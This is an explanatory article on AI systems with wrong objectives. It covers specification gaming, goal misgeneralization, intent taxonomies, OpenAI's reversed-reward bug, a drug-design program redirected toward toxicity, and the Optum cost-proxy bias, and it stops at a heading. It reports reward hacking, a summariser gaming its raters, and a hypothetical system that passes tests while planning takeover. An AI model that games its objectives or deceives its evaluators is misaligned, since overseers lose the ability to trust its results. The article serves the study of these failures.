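# Misaligned AI applications: objectives that are wrong by mistake or harmful by design

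## What it means for an AI application to have the wrong objective

An AI model is a trained program that turns inputs into outputs. An AI application combines a model with a purpose, instructions, data, tools, users and a setting. One company can use the same language model in a homework tutor, a debt-collection chat window and an agent that edits software, but each application has its own aim and users and can cause different kinds of harm. An application's objective is whatever its makers built, trained or told it to achieve. The objective can be a reward, which is a number that training pushes up, a quantity that the model learns to predict, or a sentence of plain English at the start of every conversation.

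An AI application is misaligned when its objective differs from what its makers wanted, or when someone gave it a harmful objective on purpose. These cases are very different morally, but the person affected may not be able to tell which one it is, because in both a system that works well produces something bad.

Researchers often use "misaligned" more narrowly, and they define it differently. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several published definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales apply the word to goals that are undesirable from a human perspective, while Joe Carlsmith applies it to unintended behaviour that comes from problems with a system's objectives. "Unintended" and "undesirable" usually coincide, but when a developer deliberately builds something harmful, the result is intended even though almost nobody else wants it. The *International AI Safety Report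 2026* (2026) says that, depending on context, misalignment can mean conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. Calling an application misaligned therefore means little unless the writer specifies whose intentions count.

### From the wish to the behaviour

*Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021), a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants. The design specification is the objective the designer puts into the system. The revealed specification is what the system does in use. For a system that learns, it helps to add a level between the design and revealed specifications for what the system picked up in training.

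Their example of a résumé screener at Amazon shows all four steps. Amazon wanted a tool that gave high ratings to strong candidates. Nobody can write "strong candidate" as a formula, so the company trained the tool on the résumés of people it had hired. The objective as written therefore came to something like "give high ratings to résumés that resemble those of past hires". Past hiring was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what Amazon wanted. The tool learned the pattern in those hires, including the gender disparity. It rated résumés from one to five stars and marked down those with female-coded language, such as the word "women's" in "women's chess club captain". Engineers on the project discovered this after several months.

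A system can be trained successfully on an objective that is wrong. A difference between the objective as written and what its designers wanted is called a specification error. In specification gaming, or reward hacking, a system exploits this difference to score well on the written objective without doing what anyone wanted. Rudner and Toner mention a boat in a racing video game that earned points by looping endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting itself on fire, and never finished the race, and a tic-tac-toe program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software.

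Crude cases like these tend to show up before release. Rudner and Toner worry more about cases that emerge slowly, such as a social media feed whose objective is to maximize time on the site or the probability of a click. Disinformation and extremist material hold some users' attention very well, so a model with either objective learns to show those users such material.

### Wrong specification, wrong goal, broken machine

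A system can also pursue the wrong goal when its written objective is right. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a simulated 3D world that must visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know at the start. It gets a positive reward for reaching the correct next sphere and a negative one for a wrong sphere. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following its partner and accumulating negative reward, even though it could observe its reward falling. It had never been rewarded for following as such, but following had earned much the same score in training as visiting the spheres in the right order, so training did little to favour one behaviour over the other.

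A learning method picks a function from a large family by its score on the training data. Two functions may both score well there and still behave differently on new data. Which one training produces depends on the model's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. The 2022 definition of goal misgeneralization adds two requirements. In the new situation, the system must still have the capabilities that the intended goal calls for, meaning that a little tuning would bring out the right behaviour, and its actual behaviour must be consistent with some other goal.

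The second requirement excludes plain malfunction. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. A working system with the wrong goal can do worse than a broken one. According to the researchers, an agent that does nothing or acts at random would usually end with a reward of 0 or 1, while the agent that competently followed the anti-expert scored far below zero.

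Rewriting the objective would not have helped here. In another experiment from the same paper, an agent had to collect apples and avoid monsters, and could pick up shields for protection. After training on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, it kept gathering shields in longer episodes even when the monsters were gone. The researchers fixed this by training on episodes of 100 steps, without changing the reward.

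The two faults are harder to separate than their names suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), associates specification gaming with an incorrect specification and goal misgeneralization with an incomplete one. If the choice of training situations counts as part of the specification, the spheres experiment had a specification problem too. A workable test is to check how the written objective scores the bad behaviour. The sphere agent's reward went down as it followed the anti-expert, so the objective was right and the learned goal was wrong. Amazon's training data favoured résumés like those of past hires, so the objective itself was wrong.

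The résumé tool could also have failed in the other ways. Suppose Amazon had labelled every past applicant correctly for ability, but nearly all the strong ones in the sample happened to have played on men's sports teams. The tool might then have learned to look for men's teams, which would be goal misgeneralization. If instead a software update had scrambled the text and the tool had given everyone three stars, that would be a malfunction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction between hazards of competence, where a model succeeds at something people do not want, and hazards of incompetence, where it fails at something they do want. Wrong objectives are mostly hazards of competence.

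### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Harm is damage, such as an injury or the loss of a job, money or privacy. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity.

Amazon's tool was hazardous from the moment it learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". It would have caused harm only if a recruiter relied on its star ratings and passed over a woman they would otherwise have interviewed. Rudner and Toner say it is unclear how far Amazon used the tool in practice, so the harm is unknown. The risk would have depended on how many recruiters used the tool, how closely they followed it, and how many women applied.

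Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that some people use "risk" to mean expected loss, the average of the possible losses weighted by their probabilities, while others use it to mean the probability of one particular catastrophe. The two are not interchangeable. Suppose one application has a 1 in 10 chance each year of doing $10,000 of damage, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing $100 million. Both have an expected loss of $1,000 a year, but hardly anyone would manage them the same way, so the methods engineers use to look for hazards before release have to keep likelihood and severity separate.

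### Whose intent

These definitions leave out blame. A hazard can come from a mistake or from malice, and to tell which, one has to specify whose intent is meant. The developer builds the model or system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user operates it. An outsider with none of these roles may still gain access to it. Schemes for sorting AI failures by intent differ mainly in whose intent they cover.

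*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by how and when they became dangerous. It combines four causes with two stages, which gives eight categories. The examples in the table are Yampolskiy's.

| | On purpose | By mistake | Environment | Independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before deployment** | Military robots, malicious software, sabotage by a programmer, tester or janitor | Bugs, badly weighted goals, goals at odds with human values | A finished system from an unknown source, such as a signal from space | A self-improving system acquires goals of its own as it grows |
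| **After deployment** | A hacker reverses the objective, or a user orders illegal acts | A misheard command, or one the user had not thought through | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware | A highly capable self-improving system tampers with its own reward, or passes every test while waiting to take over |

The "on purpose" column covers harm intended by anyone, including a weapons maker, a disgruntled tester, a hacker or a user who gives bad orders. The division by time only partly separates these cases. Yampolskiy admits that most problems would fit several cells and says that he puts each where it is most likely to occur. Some placements are still strange. He puts the swearing of IBM's Watson system under "independently", though he traces it to bad data. He also puts a system that the Islamic State designs and builds correctly to enforce Sharia law under "by mistake", though it does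 exactly what its makers intended and only other people would call it malevolent.

His main claim is that AI made dangerous on purpose deserves the most attention, because a malicious designer can build in every other kind of fault. The sceptic's usual answer, that the feared side effects may never appear, does not apply to a system designed to be dangerous. His argument concerns how severe the harm could be. Estimating how often it occurs requires records of real incidents, such as those behind CSET's study of harm mechanisms.

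Security engineers use the word "intentional" more narrowly. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, calls a failure intentional when an active adversary subverts the system, for example to make it misclassify something, extract private training data or steal the algorithm. It calls a failure unintentional when the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. "Intentional" here refers to the attacker's intent. The attacker is usually an outsider, though in two of the eleven listed attacks a malicious machine learning provider turns on a customer.

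Seven of the eleven attacks don't require breaking into the system. People corrupted Tay, Microsoft's Twitter chatbot, just by talking to it, because its training included some of its past conversations. In an experiment with a program that predicted doses of the blood thinner warfarin, researchers added malicious samples at a rate of 8% and changed the predicted dose by 75.06% for half of the patients.

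The list of unintentional failures is shorter and more mixed. It includes reward hacking, where the stated reward differs from the true one, and side effects, where a system disrupts its surroundings while pursuing its goal. The other four entries have little to do with objectives. They are changed conditions, naturally difficult inputs, corrupted inputs such as tilted or noisy images, and incomplete testing. A classifier that misreads a blurry photograph, for example, is not formally correct in any obvious sense. The scheme was meant to give engineers a shared list of threats to check before release. It succeeded in this, and Microsoft changed its development process to use it. But the scheme does not cover developers who set out to do harm, because a system that does the harm its developer intended has not failed.

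The 2025 paper from Google DeepMind sorts by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and nearly always measures that against the wishes of the developer. It names four areas:

- **Misuse**: the user intentionally uses the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment**: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- **Mistakes**: the system causes harm without knowing that its outputs would do so, as when an agent running a power grid overloads a line that, unknown to it, needs maintenance.
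- **Structural risks**: harm comes out of the dealings of many people, organisations or systems, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

"Knowingly" has an unusual meaning here. A system "knows" a reason for its harmful output if that reason is present in the system or its training, so that one could in principle predict the output from there, even if the system cannot put the reason into words. A joke about death told to a user at a funeral is a mistake, because the system had no information about the funeral. A lending program that marks down minority applicants is misaligned, because the bias is in the program itself. By this standard, Amazon's tool was misaligned too. Yampolskiy would presumably classify it as "by mistake, before deployment". In Microsoft's list it is closest to reward hacking, although that entry is about reinforcement learning (training by reward).

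Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their four areas overlap and leave things out. They chose them because bad people and bad AI systems call for different defences. Two consequences of this choice matter for applications. First, they hold that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for given inputs, while the other three areas require examining the whole deployment. That is reasonable when training has put the objective into the model, but it works badly when a deployer has written the objective as instructions, since the fault may then lie in the instructions. Second, a developer who builds a harmful system on purpose again falls outside the four areas. Such harm is neither misuse nor misalignment, because both have to go against the developer's intent.

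Other recent schemes fix some of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) counts as misuse any case in which people intentionally deploy AI to cause harm, and adds that the system may be working exactly as designed. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting called the Columbia Convening, distinguishes the builder's malice from the user's. It notes that a user's intent is hard to discern and may change, which makes the user's abilities a separate thing to assess. *Astra* (2026) records timing, responsible party and intent as separate entries, which is probably the sounder method. However, its entry for a design fault names "the AI System" as the responsible party and so omits the person who designed it.

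### Reading misalignment off a bad outcome

This sorting assumes that one can find out what somebody intended. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, doubts that people usually do. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or a result that the user would have approved of if asked. After an accident, one can pick whichever of these the outcome violates. Almost any harm then counts as unintended, and "misaligned" comes to mean whatever went wrong, so no evidence could refute a claim of misalignment. Inferring harm from misalignment fails too, because a misaligned system may happen to do no damage.

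He gives the example of an AI system that invents the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000. Judged by the intentions and knowledge of the time, the system has done well. But if transformers contribute to some great harm decades later, anyone who judges alignment by consequences must call the original system misaligned, and there is no rule for how many decades to wait before judging.

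The social media feed shows how easily this happens with real applications. Rudner and Toner write that the ideal objective would "presumably" have been engagement without radicalising anybody. That is a fair guess, but outsiders made it after the harm was known.

Großmann's own reply is to fix the target beforehand and judge the system against that. Courts similarly decide negligence by asking what a person could have known at the time, rather than reasoning back from the injury. Researchers already work this way. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions between programmers and coding agents, records misalignment only when an agent departs from an instruction or intention that the programmer expressed. It therefore doesn't count an agent that starts rewriting code nobody asked it to touch. The study also relies slightly on hindsight, because it uses the programmer's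 later corrections to show that something went wrong.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) uses a detector to judge each action of a computer-using agent before the agent carries it out, so the detector has to predict the action's consequences. An action is aligned if it serves the user's instruction rather than a command planted in the environment, has no unauthorised or undesired consequences, and can reasonably be seen as a step towards the task. An aligned action can still be clumsy or fail altogether.

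Writing the target down beforehand only works if developers record what they want the system to do as well as the objective they give it. Amazon's tool did nothing wrong by its objective, but it would fail against a plain statement of intent written before training began, such as "rate strong candidates highly, whatever their sex". The written intent can itself be harmful, and a system that fulfils it perfectly is then aligned with its maker and dangerous to everybody else. Whether a system departed from the written intent should therefore be judged separately from whether that intent was harmful.

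Großmann doesn't think a fixed target solves alignment as a whole, because human values differ between people, conflict with one another and change over time, partly under the influence of AI systems themselves. This seems a strong objection to the idea of aligning AI with humanity, but it is much weaker against a single application. He grants that narrow, well-specified objectives can be achieved under restricted conditions. An employer, for example, can say on one page what a résumé tool is for and what it must not do.

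### When an incomplete objective is dangerous

Even a well-written objective leaves something out. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that whether an omission becomes dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the actions available to the system. Rudner and Toner's simplest example is a robot that should move a mug, within a certain time, without breaking the mug or anything else. Suppose the written objective leaves out "anything else". The omission is harmless on a bare table, but if a row of wine glasses stands between the robot and the mug, the robot may break them unless its arm moves too slowly to knock anything over.

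The same point can be stated mathematically for a finite set of possible policies, where a policy is a rule for how the system acts. H(π) is the value of policy π by the standard people actually hold, and S(π) is its value by the written objective. If S(π) = a·H(π) + b for every policy, with constant a and b and a > 0, the two can give different numbers without harm because they rank all policies in the same order. The written objective has a dangerous defect when people would find at least one of the policies that maximise S unacceptable. Even then, the system may never carry out that policy, because its training fell short of the maximum or because its permissions block the action.

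If S and H differ by at most ε for every policy, choosing a policy by the written objective S loses at most 2ε as measured by H. To see this, let h be the best policy by H and s the best by S. Then H(h) ≤ S(h) + ε ≤ S(s) + ε ≤ H(s) + 2ε. This guarantee covers only what H measures. It also requires the error to be small for every policy, but developers normally know the error only for the behaviour they have tested, and optimisation may lead the system to policies where it is far larger.

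## One reversed objective, by accident and on purpose

When the constant a in S = a·H + b is negative, the written objective ranks all policies in reverse, with the worst first. A misplaced minus sign can cause this. In 2019, a coding error at OpenAI reversed the reward of a language model during training. Two years later, researchers at a drug-discovery company deliberately reversed part of their program's objective to test whether it could design poisons. Both reversals happened in experiments, not in deployed products.

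### The sign error at OpenAI

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue passages of fiction in a "positive and happy" way. Raters read a short excerpt and picked the best of four possible continuations. The researchers used these choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores a text by predicting how much raters would like it. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its continuations scored highly. The training used only 5,000 comparisons, and raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time.

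As a safeguard, raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, and not to choose it even if it was cheerful.

While reorganising its code, the team introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. The model then got the most reward for text that raters had learned to mark lowest. It soon produced only sexually explicit text, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only after training had finished. They call the bug remarkable because the output was fluent rather than gibberish, and about as bad as possible by the standard of the raters' instructions.

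### Why the text stayed fluent

The rating was only one part of the objective. The other part was a pull towards the original model, which Ziegler and colleagues added as a penalty:

R(x) = r(x) − β·log(π(x)/p(x))

Here r(x) is the rating of reply x, p(x) is the probability that the original model would write it, and π(x) is the probability that the model in training would write it. The positive number β sets the strength of the pull. The average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over replies from the model in training is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models are identical and grows as their probabilities diverge.

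The penalty keeps the model's output close to text that the reward model scores reliably. In the fiction task, the penalty also had to keep the writing coherent, because the raters judged only style. Without the penalty, a model trained for cheerfulness drifts into nonsense that scores well.

The policy with the highest average R has a simple form:

π\*(x) = p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) over all replies, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. *FlipGuard* (2024), a paper on training from preferences, traces this solution to work by Peters and Schaal in 2007 and to later papers by Korbak, Rafailov and their colleagues. The solution follows from rearranging the formula as r(x) = β·log(π\*(x)/p(x)) + β·log Z and substituting this into R. The average of R under any policy π is then β·log Z − β·KL(π, π\*). The first term is the same for every policy, and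 the divergence in the second is never negative, so the best choice is π = π\*.

In an invented example, a model has three possible replies to a message, and β = 1.

| Reply | Original probability | Rating | After training, right sign | After training, rating reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 0.50 | +2 | 0.890 | 0.076 |
| Flat | 0.45 | 0 | 0.108 | 0.507 |
| Abusive | 0.05 | −2 | 0.002 | 0.416 |

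With the right sign, training multiplies the weight of the abusive reply by exp(−2), about 0.14, and the reply nearly disappears. If the rating is reversed and the pull is left intact, the multiplier becomes exp(2), about 7.4, and after division by Z the probability of abuse rises from 0.05 to about 0.42. The flat reply is still the most likely one, because the original model gave it a high probability and reversing the sign leaves its rating at 0. A weaker pull raises the probability of abuse further, to 0.86 at β = 0.5 and 0.997 at β = 0.25.

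The formula only multiplies the original model's probabilities, so a reply with a probability of zero stays at zero. The reversed reward therefore taught GPT-2 nothing new about explicit writing and only made it much more likely to produce explicit text it could already write.

Reversing the whole of R would have had a different result. The penalty for straying from the original model would have become a bonus, and random strings would have earned the largest bonus. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), and the continuations were 24 tokens long. For a string picked at random, −log p(x) averages at least 24·log(50,257), or about 260. The researchers had scaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 on the original model's output, so unless β was very small, the bonus would have outweighed the ratings and the model would have produced gibberish.

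According to Ziegler and colleagues, the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, yet the model was "still regularizing towards natural language". They don't give the algebra. Most likely, the bug reversed the penalty twice, once on its own and once as part of R, so the two reversals cancelled. That leaves −r(x) − β·log(π(x)/p(x)), the case in the last column of the table.

The pull toward GPT-2 kept the text fluent but did little to keep it decent. In the sentiment runs that raters evaluated, the team adjusted β during training to hold the divergence from GPT-2 at about 10 nats (units based on the natural logarithm). If a model writes only one kind of text but keeps GPT-2's proportions within that kind, its divergence is log(1/q), where q is that kind's share of GPT-2's output. At 10 nats, q is about 1 in 22,000. If the faulty run had a similar target, the model could have written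 only a kind of text that GPT-2 would produce once in 22,000 attempts.

### The drug-design experiment

Spiez Convergence is a Swiss conference series on how advances in chemistry and biology affect the treaties against chemical and biological weapons. For its 2021 meeting, the organisers invited a small drug-discovery company to talk about how others might misuse its technology. The company's program proposes new molecules and scores them with models that predict their effects. Normally, predicted toxicity lowers a molecule's score. The researchers made it raise the score instead, and in under six hours the program proposed about 40,000 molecules that passed the threshold they had set.

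Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, from the two institutions that run the conference, report in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (2022) that the output included a known chemical weapon and thousands of structures with higher predicted toxicity. The company's staff had not expected this. Urbina, one of the researchers, describes in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* how closely the experiment resembled their routine search for medicines.

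In both this case and the OpenAI bug, the reversal affected only part of the system. The drug program had already learned what plausible molecules look like, which kept its search away from chemical nonsense, much as the pull kept GPT-2 writing English. The comparison is loose, since nothing indicates that the company used the formula above. In both cases, the reversal also made the system seek what a safeguard was meant to avoid, and the more accurately a system can recognise such outputs, the better it can find them once somebody reverses the sign. The company had built its toxicity models to avoid dangerous molecules, and OpenAI had told its raters to mark down explicit text so that the model would avoid it.

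The researchers did slightly more than change the sign of the objective, because they also used their knowledge of chemistry to narrow the search. But *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a recent review of computational drug design, seems right to say that such methods work the same way whatever the sign of their objective. It also says that the experiment showed how easily somebody can redirect such a program, but did not show that the resulting molecules were toxic.

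### What 40,000 candidates amount to

The figure is the number of predictions above a threshold, so it depends on the threshold chosen. Nobody made any of the molecules or tested them on anything living, and the researchers did not run the software that estimates whether a chemist could make them.

There is also a statistical reason to doubt the toxicity scores, because a search that keeps only the highest-scoring candidates will collect many whose toxicity the model overestimates. Such errors are more likely when candidates differ from the model's training examples. Here the candidates were in a region of chemical space quite separate from the molecules used to train the toxicity model, so the scores were extrapolations. But the program also generated several known chemical weapons that were absent from its training data, which suggests that the extrapolation had some value. Some of the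 new molecules may well be as dangerous as predicted, but nobody can say how many without experiments.

Turning even a correct prediction into a weapon would be difficult. Margaret Kosal, a specialist in chemical and biological weapons quoted in *Security challenges by AI-assisted protein design*, points out that making and safely handling even a well-known substance takes expertise and materials, and that both are harder when nobody has studied the substance's properties. Brackmann and colleagues add that someone who wanted a chemical weapon would find it easier to use an established one than to develop a new one, and that the treaty bans new ones too.

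These objections apply to the threat from this list of molecules, and they may weaken with time. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences*, a 2026 review, says that equipment, regulated ingredients and practical know-how still limit the risk, but that AI models are gradually lowering these barriers. The objections don't undermine the narrower finding that a company that had spent years trying to avoid toxicity needed less than a working day to make its program seek it. Before the invitation, the company had never considered that anyone might do this.

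### The same sign, different remedies

The objective −r(x) does not show who added the minus sign or why. At OpenAI, nobody wanted the reversed objective. The drug researchers wanted it but not the harm; they aimed to warn people, and they withheld the details. Someone who stole their modified program to find a weapon would want both the reversed objective and the harm, yet the program would work the same way. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the objective, such as from the code's history or what people wrote to each other about it.

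Testing is the obvious remedy for the bug. A programmer can take one reply that raters clearly liked and one they clearly disliked, and have the software block training if the disliked reply earns a higher reward. A whole training run can also serve as a test. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the raters with an automatic sentiment classifier, so they knew the true reward and could compare the trained model with the theoretical optimum. Repeating such a run after each major code change would expose a reversed sign, because the true reward would fall during training.

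The researchers thought they could have prevented the outcome by letting raters stop the run, just as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull an Andon cord to halt the assembly line. This makes sense because in some of their runs, raters kept receiving fresh output from the model, and the team retrained the reward model on the raters' answers. If the faulty run worked this way, raters were giving explicit text low marks while the reversed sign turned every low mark into a reward. In that case, they could have seen the problem while the researchers slept but had no way to stop the run.

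Such checks work well for a reversed sign because the result is so blatant. They would have missed a subtler fault in the same project, where the sign was correct and the model was doing well by its ratings. When the team trained GPT-2 to summarise texts, the model learned to copy. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of its output for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% and 84% of the time respectively. The researchers disagreed with the raters. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the post that announced the work, says that the human summaries were accurate and captured the overall message better. The researchers suspected that raters in a hurry looked for copied sentences, since copying is quick to check and usually keeps a summary true. Rewards based on users' ratings can also go wrong without being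 noticed.

Testing does not stop someone from reversing an objective deliberately. Tests of the drug researchers' modified program would have confirmed that it rewarded toxicity, as they intended. Limiting who can use such a program, and for what, does help, but those limits would not have caught OpenAI's bug, because everyone involved was authorized. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* (Campbell, Herington and White, 2026) describes a chain of steps from the wish to do harm, through design and manufacture, to use. Each step is a barrier, so a defender can also intervene after the design stage, for instance by controlling ingredients.

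Safeguards at the design stage can apply to a program's use, its model or its training data. A provider that runs the program on its own servers can filter requests and results, but this fails once people can download the program, and determined users may get round the filters. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is expensive. Neither measure stops people who build their own systems, as the makers of some criminal chatbots do. Deleting the most dangerous examples from the training data may not work either, because a model can extrapolate from the rest, as the drug program did when it proposed weapons that were not in its training data.

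Campbell and colleagues propose keeping the sensitive examples but adding random errors to them, so that a model trained on the data predicts badly in the dangerous region and well elsewhere. In their tests, this raised prediction errors in the intended region. For real molecules, however, they tested predictions of how readily the molecules dissolve in fat, so the method has not yet been shown to work for toxicity. They intend it to hinder individuals and small groups, since a state could collect its own data. It also has a drawback for everyone else, because drug companies need accurate toxicity predictions to keep dangerous molecules out of medicines.

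## A patient-ranking program that predicted cost instead of illness

US hospitals used a program to choose which patients needed extra help. It ranked patients by how much it predicted their care would cost. The fault in this program was much harder to see than the one in OpenAI's training run, which was obvious to anyone who read the output, because the program gave only one number per patient and the numbers were accurate. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with medical records and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

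The program was Optum's Impact Pro. Optum belongs to UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States. Hospitals and insurers apply programs of this type to about 200 million Americans a year, according to industry estimates.

### From a score to extra care

Many US health systems offer patients with complex needs "high-risk care management", which provides dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and closer coordination of treatment. The service is expensive, so hospitals have to choose whom to enrol.

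Ideally it would choose the patients who would benefit most, but that would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without the service. Health systems usually avoid this problem by assuming that patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Patient records don't contain a measure of need, so Optum trained its program to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy.

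A program's target variable, or label, is the quantity it learns to predict. Impact Pro's label was cost, which it predicted from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and past costs. Optum left out race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients for enrolment if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. It referred patients who scored above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who reviewed their details and considered whether they would benefit.

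Cost seemed a reasonable choice. Sicker people need and receive more care on average, and insurers already record what it costs. Care management is also partly meant to save money, and the patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, under which a hospital bears some of the financial risk of their care. Optum was not unusual in choosing cost. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten widely used programs, including Impact Pro, it measured their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

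### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital, covering 2013 to 2015. They tested whether the score was calibrated across race, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score R have the same average outcome Y:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

At the same risk score, Black patients had more active chronic conditions than White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients averaged 4.8 conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. Based on estimates from earlier research, the gap in long-term blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in mortality.

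Black and White patients with the same score had nearly the same costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

Both results can hold because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average. The system spent less on their specialist care and inpatient surgery but more on their emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Distrust and discrimination probably matter too. In a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors, those with a Black doctor were more likely to take up recommended preventive care.

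### Why accuracy tests could not find the fault

Two hypothetical patients each have five chronic conditions. The first patient's care will cost $9,000 next year. The second lives far from a clinic and can't easily leave work, so she will get less care, at a cost of $7,200. The program predicts both costs to the dollar. The hospital enrols everyone above $8,000, so only the first patient gets a nurse.

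If cost rises in proportion to the number of conditions, the first patient costs $1,800 per condition and the second $1,440. The second would need a sixth condition to qualify, which would bring her total cost to $8,640. Someone with the first patient's access to care would cost $7,200 with only four conditions, the same as the second patient costs with five. The program would give both people the same score despite the one-condition difference, which is close to the gap in the real data.

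An accuracy test compares predicted costs with actual costs. Here every difference is zero, and adding more patients like these or grouping them by race, age or income would not change that. The test doesn't include the number of conditions, so its results would be the same if the second patient had ten conditions at the same cost. Finding the fault requires data on a second outcome, such as illness, that the program was never trained to predict.

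Testing on cost can even favour the worse program. Suppose a simpler program knows only how many conditions each patient has. It predicts $8,100 for both patients, the average of their costs. Each prediction is wrong by $900, but the program enrols both patients.

Something similar happens with real data. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) describes simple and complex models trained on data from the Obermeyer study to predict future costs. Each model was tested on how well it identified patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some inputs could make a model both more accurate and fairer by this measure. A likely reason is that some inputs improve a cost forecast by indicating how easily a patient gets care, which is only weakly related to how ill the patient is.

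### What a different target changes

Black patients made up 17.7% of those whom the program automatically identified for enrolment. Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019) reported that an unbiased program would have raised this to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers repeatedly swapped a White patient just above the threshold with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the patients on either side were equally healthy. These swaps relied on knowing how ill each patient was. A working program has to predict illness from last year's claims, so it would probably raise the share by less.

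A second experiment shows roughly how much less. The researchers used two thirds of their data to train three new programs in the same way, each with a different target, and tested them on the rest. The table gives the share of costs and illness accounted for by patients at or above the 97th percentile of each program's scores, and the share of those patients who were Black.

| Target variable | All costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
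|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total cost to chronic conditions raised the share of Black patients from 14.1% to 26.7%. Each program did best on the outcome it was trained to predict, so a developer can't choose between them by comparing how accurately each predicts its own target.

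The table also weakens the financial case for predicting total cost. Care management raises spending on primary care and saves money mainly by preventing the medical crises that put people in hospital. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore look for avoidable costs, but the program that predicted total cost found fewer of them than the one that predicted avoidable cost.

### Optum's reply

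The researchers contacted Optum, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and got the same result. By one measure, Black patients in that data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target was still experimental when the study came out, and the researchers were working with Optum, unpaid, on a better predictor for a future version.

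In public the company was more defensive. Morse, in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, quotes a statement that calls both the hospital's use of the model and the researchers' conclusions "misleading". Optum said the cost model was one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

The hospital's records allow a partial check of this defence. Of the patients it enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each band of scores would have given 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected only a small part of the disparity, although they and the hospital's eligibility rules did change who got a place. Enrolled patients accounted for 2.9% of all costs, whereas the same number of patients with the highest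 predicted costs would have accounted for 10.0%.

None of this shows that hospitals would do better without such a program. Rayid Ghani, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Nature that audits should always compare an algorithm with human decisions before anyone assumes that it makes things worse. His team's unpublished comparisons in public health, criminal justice and education found that the algorithms were biased, but less so than people. The Obermeyer study can't settle whether that holds for care management, because the doctors chose after the program had flagged patients to them. It also measured who was selected but not what happened to those who weren't, so the number of people harmed is unknown.

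### Bias or specification error

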